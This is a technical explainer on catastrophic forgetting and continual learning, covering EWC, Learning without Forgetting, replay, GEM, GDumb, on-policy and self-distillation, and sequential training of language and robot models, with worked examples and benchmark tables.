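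### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, called their penalty elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. They derive it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let θ stand for all the weights, and D_A and D_B for the data of an old task A and a new task B. If the two sets of data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

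The left side measures how well the weights suit both tasks. On the right, log p(D_B | θ) is the negative of the loss on task B, and log p(D_B) does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. The remaining term, log p(θ | D_A), contains everything about task A. If we could store that function after task A, we could delete task A's data and still get the same result as joint training.

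For a large network, nobody can store it exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the value that the weight had at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F(i) · (θ(i) − θ_A(i))², summed over all weights i

where θ_A(i) is the old value of weight i, F(i) is its importance to task A, and λ is a number, chosen by trial, that sets how much the old task counts. Each term works like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

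The importance F(i) is the Fisher information of weight i. To compute it, one runs the trained network on examples of task A, calculates how strongly a small change in weight i would affect the log-probability of the network's answer, and averages the squares of these sensitivities. According to van de Ven and Tolias (2019) in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, the original version uses the answer to which the network gives the highest probability. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes a version that uses the labels in the data instead, and van de Ven and Tolias found that the choice made little difference. Near the end of training, F(i) approximates the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value.

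Suppose a network has two weights. Its loss on task A is lowest at (1, 1), with a curvature of 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second:

L_A = ½ · [10 · (θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1 · (θ₂ − 1)²]

Task B has its lowest loss at (3, 3), with a curvature of 1 for both weights:

L_B = ½ · [(θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)²]

The network has learned task A and now trains on task B:

| | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
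|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | (3, 3) | 20.2 | 0 |
| Equal penalty of 5.05 on both weights | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.18, 2.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (1.02, 2.00) | 0.05 | 2.46 |

With λ = 1, EWC holds the first weight near 1, because task A depends on it heavily, and lets the second move most of the way to 3. Penalizing both weights equally, with the same average strength, does worse on both tasks. Raising λ to 10 protects task A further but worsens performance on task B.

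EWC does so well here because the loss on A is an exact parabola. The penalty at λ = 1 therefore equals the loss on A, and EWC gives the same result as joint training. In a real network, the parabola matches the old loss only near the old weights. EWC also ignores how weights work together, as the network from the first section, whose output for (x, y) is ax + by, shows. After the first task, in which (1, 1) should give 1, both weights are 0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, both weights have an importance of 1. The second task requires (1, 0) to give 0. With λ = 1, EWC lowers a to 0.25 and leaves b at 0.5, so the network outputs 0.75 on the first task and 0.25 on the second. Both outputs are wrong, although a = 0, b = 1 solves both tasks. The first task depends only on the sum a + b, but EWC penalizes changes to each weight even when the sum stays the same. Keeping an importance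 for every pair of weights would fix this, but a network with a million weights has about half a trillion pairs.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, in which every task uses the same handwritten digits but shuffles their pixels in its own fixed order. Without protection, the network forgot the first shuffle while learning the second. An equal penalty on all weights preserved the first shuffle but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many shuffles in a row with only a modest rise in error, whereas earlier methods had worked for about two. When two tasks differed only slightly, the network used the same weights for both in every layer. When they differed a lot, it used separate weights in the early layers but still shared the later ones, presumably because the answers were the same ten digits.

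A harder test used ten Atari games. The agent trained on one game at a time, returning to each, and could earn at most 1 point per game, for human-level play. Without protection, it never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC it learned several, but its total was lower than that of ten separate networks. Besides the penalty, the agent was helped by a larger network, with about four times as many weights as the standard one and a few settings in every layer that were specific to each game. It also kept a store of recent play for each game and had a module that recognised which game was on the screen.

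To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was weaker on important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the importance values were informative. But noise confined to weight changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise that was weaker on important weights. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights. DeepMind (2017) was nonetheless optimistic, announcing that catastrophic forgetting is "not an insurmountable challenge for neural networks".

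### Learning without Forgetting

A network's weights matter only because of the outputs they produce, so a method can also let the weights change and protect the outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) does this without any old data. One of its examples is a household robot that can already recognise common objects and has to learn the ones in its new home.

Before training on the new task, they run the old network on the new task's images and record its outputs for the old task. If the old task was to recognise birds and the new one is to recognise aircraft, they record the score the network gives each aircraft image for each kind of bird. They then add output units for the new classes and train only these for a while. Finally, they train all the weights on a loss with two parts. One part penalises wrong labels on the new images, and the other penalises departures from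 the recorded outputs.

Matching a network's recorded answers is called distillation. The recorded answers are probabilities, and the small ones carry information about which classes look alike. To give the small probabilities more influence, Li and Hoiem raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. They chose T = 2, which turns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

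In Li and Hoiem's experiments, this preserved performance on old tasks far better than fine-tuning did. To their surprise, it often did better on the new task too, and they suggest that the old answers kept the network from fitting the new data too closely. However, new images may contain little information about the old task. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the method helps when the old and new tasks are similar. In experiments with A-LTM, a nearly identical method from the same period, fine-tuning did much more damage than Li and Hoiem had seen, and A-LTM's developers concluded that preserving old performance required the original data. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a network trained on a large dataset and added smaller ones, while the A-LTM experiments started with a small dataset and added a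 larger one.

### Longer chains

EWC as Kirkpatrick and colleagues first described it adds a new set of springs after each task, so the stored values grow with the chain even though the network does not. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, avoid this with online EWC, which keeps one set. The springs pull towards the weights from the latest step, and their stiffness is a running total:

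F_total = γ · F_previous total + F_latest task

With γ slightly below 1, the importance of old tasks fades gradually, which frees some capacity for new ones. The method also rescales the Fisher values for each task, because otherwise tasks the network answered more confidently would get stronger penalties for no good reason.

Accumulating penalties also make new tasks harder to learn. Schwarz and colleagues trained networks on up to five Atari games and then on a new one, and compared the final score on the new game with that of a network trained only on that game. Plain fine-tuning reached 117% of that score after one earlier game and 98% after five. EWC and online EWC reached 49% to 57%, so EWC protected the old games partly by limiting how well the network learned the new one.

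Progress and Compress avoids this conflict by using separate networks, both of fixed size, for learning and remembering. The "active column" learns the new task with no penalty and can draw on features from the "knowledge base", which stays frozen. The active column is then frozen, and the knowledge base is trained to reproduce its outputs by distillation, while online EWC protects what the knowledge base already holds. When Schwarz and colleagues reset the active column before each game, it reached 125% to 129% of the single-game score on the new game, however many games had come before. Distillation can still lose some of that performance, so the important test is how well the knowledge base performs on all the tasks.

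They measured this on 50 alphabets of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, one task per alphabet, and went through the whole sequence up to five times. The last column counts the stored values, in thousands:

| | Accuracy after one pass (%) | After five passes (%) | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per alphabet | 88.3 | – | 5,680 |
| Progressive networks | 86.5 | – | 108,000 |
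| Plain fine-tuning | 26.2 | 60.7 | 217 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 62.1 | 66.5 | 217 |
| EWC | 67.3 | 76.0 | 11,100 |
| Online EWC | 70.0 | 79.2 | 446 |
| Progress and Compress | 70.3 | 82.8 | 659 |

After one pass, the usual form of the chain in this field, Progress and Compress was no better than online EWC within the noise, and both were about 18 points behind separate networks. But these two methods used roughly a tenth of the storage of separate networks, or less. The original EWC needed twice as much storage as 50 separate networks. Learning without Forgetting performed very well for about five alphabets and then declined, which fits its dependence on new images that resemble old ones. Extra passes helped a great deal, but they require access to the earlier alphabets' data.

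### Replaying old examples

If old data is available, the simplest protection is to keep training on some of it. Experience replay stores a small sample from each task and mixes it into the training data for later ones. The total loss is a weighted sum of the loss on new examples and the loss on stored ones. In van de Ven and Tolias's experiments, the loss on new examples has a weight of 1/N when the model learns the Nth task, and the loss on stored examples has the remaining 1 − 1/N. At the fifth task, stored examples therefore get 80% of the weight.

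Replay works more directly than a penalty because the old examples show which changes to the network's current weights would do harm, while the Fisher values were computed at the weights it had at the end of an earlier task. Replay also trains the network to tell old classes from new ones, since both appear in the same training data. A method called iCaRL also uses the stored images to classify new ones. It compares a new image's features with the average features of each class's stored images and picks the class with the nearest average.

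Replay can also work without stored examples. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) pairs a "solver" network, which performs the tasks, with a generator network, which produces imitations of the training data. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces imitations of earlier inputs and the old solver labels them. A new generator and solver then train on a mixture of these labeled imitations and the new task's real data. As Schwarz and colleagues point out, this moves the forgetting problem into the generator, which must retain what all the old data looked like. The next generator also trains on any flaws in the imitations.

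### Gradient episodic memory

When stored examples are added to the loss, the network can memorise them if the store is small. GEM, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with the accuracy matrix, instead requires only that the loss on each old task's stored examples does not increase. The loss can still decrease, so later learning can improve an old task, which frozen parts and fixed recorded answers both prevent.

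To check this at every training step, GEM computes the gradient g for the new task, which gives the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. GEM also computes a gradient g(k) from the stored examples of each old task k. For a small step, the loss on task k does not rise as long as the two gradients do not point in opposing directions, or in symbols

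g · g(k) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If this holds for all old tasks, GEM takes the step as it is. If not, it replaces g with the closest direction that satisfies every condition. For a single old task, that direction is

g − [(g · g(k)) / (g(k) · g(k))] · g(k)

In the two-weight example from EWC, suppose training on task B has moved the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). The gradient for B is now (−1.9, −1.9) and the gradient for A is (1, 0.01). Their dot product is −1.919, so an ordinary step would increase the loss on A. The corrected gradient is about (0.02, −1.88), which leaves the first weight almost still and moves the second towards 3 nearly as fast as an ordinary step would. EWC has much the same effect, but GEM computes its correction from the old examples themselves, at the current weights.

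Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each with the handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Every task had 1,000 examples, and the network saw each one once. GEM finished with an average accuracy of 86% and a backward transfer of +0.05, so old tasks had improved slightly. EWC finished at 55%, with a backward transfer of −0.19. A network trained in one pass over all the examples in shuffled order reached 83%.

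However, GEM stored 5,120 examples (256 per task), about a quarter of all the training data. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, its accuracy fell from 65.4% with 5,120 stored images to 48.7% with 200. GEM also computes a gradient for every earlier task at every step, so training slows as the chain grows. A later version, A-GEM, saves time by applying a single condition to the stored examples of all old tasks together.

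### Withholding the task identity

In many early experiments, the network knew which task each test input belonged to, or did not need to know. Van de Ven and Tolias compared the main methods in all three settings, task-, domain- and class-incremental. They used the same network for almost everything and searched widely for the best strength of each penalty. Accuracy on Split MNIST, the five pairs of digits, was as follows in per cent:

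| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| iCaRL, 2,000 stored images | – | – | 94.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

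In the left column, every method looks like a success. In the right column, EWC scored no better than no protection at all.

A likely reason is that EWC protected only the network's ability to tell 0 from 1. Those were the only possible answers in the first step, so the Fisher values measured which weights mattered for that distinction. No step trained the network to tell 1 from 3. In the second step, every image is a 2 or a 3, so training can lower the loss by raising the scores of those two answers for any image. The weights that feed those outputs had no importance for the first task, so the penalty does not restrain them. Replay avoids this by training the network on old and new digits in the same step.

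Permuted MNIST, the benchmark that made EWC well known, is a favourable test for it. All the tasks have the same ten answers, and EWC reached 94.3% without being told which shuffle was used, against 78.5% for no protection. When the network also had to identify the shuffle, EWC fell to 25.0%, while generative replay scored 92.2%. Learning without Forgetting scored only 69.8% even when told the shuffle, 12 points below an unprotected network given the same information, because pixels shuffled in a new order carry almost no information about how the network should treat the old order.

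These experiments also explain some contradictory reports about EWC. Other researchers had found that it did poorly on Split MNIST even when the network was told the task. Van de Ven and Tolias got it to work by making λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual. EWC needs such a large λ here because the Fisher values are tiny. Telling two digits apart is so easy that, by the end of training, small changes in the weights hardly affect the network's answers.

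They caution that handwritten digits are easy to imitate, so generative replay might not do as well on richer data. Later results support this. In one set of published results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, generative replay scored 15.3%, about the same as no protection, while replaying stored photographs scored 41.3%. The generator also took up eleven times as much memory as the stored photographs.

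### Training from scratch on the stored examples

Those CIFAR-10 figures come from a comparison that raised a more awkward question about how much these methods learn from the chain beyond what their stored examples contain. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) proposed a method with no chain. It fills a fixed number of memory slots as data arrives, keeping the number of examples per class as even as it can. When a new class appears and the memory is full, it deletes random examples from the largest class. When someone needs a model, it trains a new network on the stored examples alone.

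In the comparison below, the tasks are pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, the model is not told the task, and each image arrives only once. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Stored images | GEM | Plain replay | Best other method | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16.8 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 500 | 17.1 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 49.3 | 61.3 |

The other methods trained on all 50,000 images as well as the stored ones, yet they ended up worse than a network trained on only 1,000. What their weights retained from the other 49,000 did not make up for the damage done during training. GEM's poor result also suggests that not raising the loss on old tasks is too weak a requirement when the network has to tell old classes from new ones.

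The comparison somewhat favored GDumb, which could train on its store any number of times, while the rules allowed the other methods only one pass over the data apart from the stored images. When methods could go over each task repeatedly, the best of them outperformed GDumb. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks with 2,000 stored images, GDumb finished at 24.1%, iCaRL at 42.9% and a method called BiC at 46.9%. So a chain can preserve far more than its stored examples contain. But the ranking changed when the chain began with 50 classes and added the other 50 one at a time. GDumb then averaged 58.4% over the steps, against 47.1% for BiC and 44.2% for iCaRL.

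GDumb also performs poorly with a small store because it learns only from the stored examples. On CIFAR-100, with the task given and 65 stored images for each of 17 tasks (1,105 in all), it scored 60.3%, while a simple replay method, TinyER, scored 68.5%. GDumb trains quickly, taking 60 seconds in one set of timings against 250 for EWC and 5,238 for GEM, but it has to start again each time someone wants an up-to-date model.

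Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues went further in *RanDumb* (2024), which stores no examples. It passes each image through a random transformation fixed before any data arrives, and trains only a linear classifier on the result. On many benchmarks where the data arrives once, this did better than deep networks that learned their features along the chain. They found the same when they replaced the random transformation with a frozen pretrained network. The features these chains learned were worse than ones that never changed, which supports freezing, at least when a good pretrained network is available.

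GDumb also provides a minimum standard for replay. A method that stores old examples should outperform a new network trained only on those examples, or else training through the chain of tasks has added nothing.

### Replay in language models

Large language models are trained in several stages, and replay has a different role in each. In continued pretraining, developers train a model further on a large body of new text, for instance to add knowledge of medicine or recent events, and replay means mixing in some of the earlier pretraining text. In their survey, Chen and colleagues judge replay competitive at this stage despite the storage it needs, but they favour adapters and similar added parts for fine-tuning on particular tasks.

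The main choice is what share of the training text should be old. If the share is r, learning from N words of new text requires training on N / (1 − r) words in total. A 5% share therefore lengthens training by about 5%, a 25% share by a third, and a 50% share doubles it. Even with a large share, continued training requires far less training than starting over. Suppose a model has already trained on 10 trillion words and its developers want to add 100 billion. Retraining from scratch would take 10.1 trillion words, while continued training with 25% replay would take about 133 billion, or roughly 1/76 as many. The share needed presumably depends on how much the new text differs from the old, since training on similar text already rehearses much of the old material.

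Developers also have to decide which examples to replay and when. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, borrow an idea from research on human memory, in which reviews work best when the gaps between them grow. They give every training example a "memory strength" m, which starts at 1 and decays as training goes on:

m(t + 1) = m(t) · exp(−h)

The decay rate h is higher for examples with high loss and lower for examples with high "stability". Replaying an example resets its strength m to 1 and raises its stability, so it then fades more slowly. The chance of replaying an example is proportional to m raised to a negative power. If that power is −1, an example with a strength of 0.3 is three times as likely to be replayed as one with a strength of 0.9. The gaps between replay sessions widen, and the share of old examples in each session falls towards a minimum.

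Lu and colleagues fine-tuned several language models with LoRA on general instructions, then on school mathematics, then on competition mathematics. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the chain were, in per cent:

| | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 57.6 | 70.1 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| Fixed replay | 58.5 | 70.5 | 29.3 | 52.8 |
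| MSSR | 59.2 | 72.5 | 31.7 | 54.5 |

The full method also had the best average on the two other models in this test, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, beating the best alternative by about one point on each. But the gains are small, and the largest one for Qwen was on competition mathematics, which the model had only just learned, so that gain cannot come from forgetting less of an earlier task. Replay may have made the model better at mathematics in general, or the mixture may have been better training data.

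Replay mattered more in a longer chain. In a sequence of 11 tasks that ended with five sets of mathematics problems, fixed replay raised one model's final score on GSM8K from 52.0% to 63.8%, and its score on the news classification task AGNews from 71.4% to 76.1%. Its final scores on two other early tasks, SciQ and BoolQ, were about one point lower with replay. The model already did well on these tasks without replay, so there was little to recover.

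### Storage, privacy and missing data

Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected to replay because the number of stored memories would have to grow with the number of tasks. A fixed store avoids this, but each task's share shrinks as tasks are added. For example, a store of 2,000 images holds 100 per class when there are 20 classes, but only 20 per class when there are 100. Small images take up little storage, and the penalties also need storage, as the Omniglot results showed. The larger burden is usually computation, since every replayed example takes up training time that could have gone to a new one.

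Privacy is a harder problem. A hospital may have permission to train on a patient's scans but not to keep them for the next training run, and Chen and colleagues call this an unresolved problem for methods that store raw examples. Penalty methods avoid it because they store only weights and importance values. Generative replay doesn't store records either, but a generator that imitates them well might reproduce details of real ones.

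The old data is often unavailable. According to Li and Hoiem, this is usually because nobody recorded it, it belongs to someone else, or it is too cumbersome to use. The problem is common with language models, because many companies publish a model's weights but not the text they trained it on. Someone who adapts such a model cannot replay the original data or compute exact values for the Fisher terms that EWC requires, since these are averages over the old examples.

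Developers who lack the original training data can use public text that resembles it, or have the language model write its own examples, as in generative replay. They can also use Learning without Forgetting, which needs only the old model and the new data. But substitute text protects only the skills that come up in it, and without the original data it is hard to find out which skills are missing.

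## Updating large pretrained models with small changes

Developers who lack a model's original training data can still choose how to train it on new data. Research on large pretrained models suggests that how much a model forgets depends largely on this choice and on the model the chain starts from. If so, ordinary training can sometimes keep a model valid on its old tasks without penalties, replay or separate parts for each task.

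### Language models as chains

Today's language models are trained in a chain of stages, each of which is a transfer step because it starts from the weights the previous stage left. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

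Later training stages can damage what a model learned in earlier ones. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for measuring forgetting over the whole sequence of stages. It notes that the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, mixed pretraining updates into reinforcement learning to limit the loss of general ability. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of the language model GLM-5 faced the same problem between successive stages of reinforcement learning.

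Nobody can list every task a pretrained model can do, so researchers check a sample. Several of the studies below use the same six tests: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, MMLU for general knowledge, TruthfulQA for resistance to popular misconceptions, IFEval for following precise instructions, and HumanEval for programming. A model that keeps its scores on all six may still have lost an ability they don't test.

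### Size and pretraining

Comparisons of pretrained networks with networks trained from random weights gave the first evidence that the starting model matters. Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained networks forgot less, and that more weights and more pretraining data both helped. Mehta and colleagues also found that pretraining reduced forgetting.

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) applies one explanation, based on geometry, to robot models. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their typical overlap, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.1 for a hundred weights and 0.001 for a million. In a large network, an update for a new task should therefore barely affect old tasks that are unrelated to it. Real updates are not random, so Hu and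 colleagues also measured the overlap. They used the same Fisher information as EWC to calculate how sharply the loss on earlier tasks curves in the direction of a new task's update. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.02 for a robot model with 7 billion weights and 0.16 for one with 12 million. The two models also differed in design and pretraining, so size may not explain the whole difference.

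However, size does not always help. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues that found forgetting during instruction training got worse as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. Larger models usually start with higher scores, so their scores may have had more room to fall.

### RL's Razor

Two ways of training the same model on the same task can cause very different amounts of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes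 the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and tested it on the six benchmarks above. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because a gentler training run usually learns less and forgets less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. With reinforcement learning, performance on old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing old skills. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on old tasks.

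Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict the damage whichever method they used. The best predictor was how much the model's answers to the new task had changed from those of the original model, as measured by KL divergence. If P(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and Q(y) is the trained model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all answers y

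Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The three trained models below are equally accurate, since each gives a right answer 98% of the time:

| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Trained, same balance of A and B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Trained to answer A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
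| Trained to answer B | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.63 |

For the second row, the sum is 0.60 · log(0.60/0.84) + 0.10 · log(0.10/0.14) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.02), or −0.20 − 0.03 + 0.81. The last model is just as accurate, but it has moved much further because its probability had to shift away from the answer that was originally most likely. Supervised fine-tuning can produce either of the bottom two rows, depending on which answer the writer of the examples happened to choose.

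Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small version of the problem. They trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone to tell odd from even. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even one, so many different patterns of answers were perfectly accurate. A curve based only on the KL divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can calculate it using only the original model and examples of the new task, without any old data.

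On the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which perfectly accurate labels would change the network least, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage in protecting old skills comes from the solutions it tends to reach, not from the method itself.

### Why the model's own answers help

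In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on its own answers, and wrong answers count against it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately in the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used both right and wrong answers from an outside source behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from on-policy training, that is, training on the current model's own outputs.

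The table shows why this keeps a model close to where it started. In 100 answers, the original model gives A about 60 times, B 10 times and C 30 times. Removing the wrong answers, C, leaves A and B in the same 6-to-1 ratio as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all answer distributions without mistakes, this one is closest to the original. Reinforcement learning repeats a similar selection in small steps. They also prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the error-free solution nearest the starting model.

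The proof leaves some gaps. It assumes that mixing any two behaviours the model can learn gives a third it can learn, which need not be true of a neural network. It also uses KL(Q‖P), with the two models swapped, although that version predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on a new task should damage old skills.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. When trained on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, the models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in most cases even without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on answers collected once from the original model was not enough, but collecting fresh answers at the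 start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting and takes less computation than generating new answers at every step.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple calculation to show how training on outside examples can erase old behaviour. It treats a model as a mixture that produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. If the training data contain only new behaviour, the loss includes the term log(1/(1 − β)), which is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero only when β is zero. Training therefore drives β to zero and so removes the old behaviour, however good it was. The calculation assumes that the old and new behaviours never overlap.

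On-policy training can also forget more than supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues represented a model's behaviour as a single bell curve and moved it from an old task to a new one. Once the curve covered the new task well, the equivalent of reinforcement learning had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task, against 0.64 for supervised fine-tuning. When the model had two bell curves, one could move while the other stayed in place. Reinforcement learning then lost almost nothing, and supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12. They argue that real language models are more like the second case. If they are right, on-policy training's advantage depends on pretraining, which gives the model many separate behaviours.

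### On-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a single verdict on a long answer does not show which part was wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a way to give feedback on every word while still training on the model's own answers. It uses a second model, the teacher, to grade the model in training, the student:

1. The student answers a prompt.
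2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given each word at that point.
3. Each word gets a score, log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability). If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3. If they agree, it is zero.
4. Training raises the probability of words with high scores and lowers that of words with low ones.

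The dense feedback means training takes much less computation. Thinking Machines cite results from the Qwen3 team, who used both methods to improve a model that already had some training in mathematics. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time to reach 67.6% on a competition test, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

For continual learning, the teacher can be an earlier version of the same model. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on their company's internal documents, either alone or mixed with general chat. The chat answers came from Qwen3-8B itself, which makes this a form of replay. They then had the trained model answer general prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Scores are in per cent:

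| | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents alone | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

No mixture of documents and chat kept the original score for following instructions, and LoRA did not prevent the loss either. Distillation recovered most of the lost score, and the model also answered more company questions correctly. But the distillation was done after the loss and used prompts chosen to exercise the lost skill.

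Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions even when Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on a fixed set of its own answers, and this happened at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's overall behaviour by chance, so training on it shifts the model a little. The stored answers then no longer quite match what the model would produce.

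### Self-distillation

A model can also be its own teacher while it learns something new. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning, a model's ability to improve from material in its input without changing its weights. In the paper's method, SDFT, the teacher receives a question together with an expert's answer, and the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. The student gradually learns to do what the teacher does, without needing the expert's answer.

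The teacher has to be better than the student but not too different from it. On a test of using software tools, the original model solved 42% of problems on its own and all of them when it could see the expert's answer. Its outputs when it saw that answer were also closer to its normal behaviour than a fine-tuned model's were (KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). During training, the teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The student learned less when the teacher never changed, and training became unstable when the latest student was used as the teacher.

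The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, trained separately on each subject. "Old" is the average over the six general tests, and all scores are in per cent:

| | Chemistry | Old | Tool use | Old | Medicine | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| The same, then repair by distillation | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
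| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned more and forgot less in all three subjects. However, its score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 after chemistry, a substantial loss that the averages don't show. Supervised fine-tuning did far worse, with a score of 35.3, but a user who relied on precise instructions would still notice SDFT's decline.

SDFT also let a single model learn the three subjects one after another and keep each skill, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined soon after training moved on to the next subject.

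SDFT needs a model that is good at learning from examples. The 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 did worse on chemistry with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, but the 7-billion version did four points better and the 14-billion version seven points better. SDFT also takes about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long, because the student has to generate answers during training.

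Later work examines how far the student should follow the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that SDFT pulls the student all the way to the teacher, which favours learning over stability, and treats this as one end of a range of possible targets. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning in learning a single task. It is therefore more important to compare the two methods over a chain of tasks, and a chain of three subjects is short.

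### Robots trained in sequence

Hu and colleagues ran a longer chain, on robot models that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on one simulated task after another, using GRPO and LoRA, with no replay, no penalty and no separate adapter for each task. In the set of tasks below, the robot had to pick up a bowl from various places and put it on a plate. Forgetting is the average drop, in points, since each task was learned:

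| | Success on the five tasks (%) | Forgetting | Success on untrained tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chain | 56.9 | – | 51.5 |
| Plain sequential training | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 52.6 |
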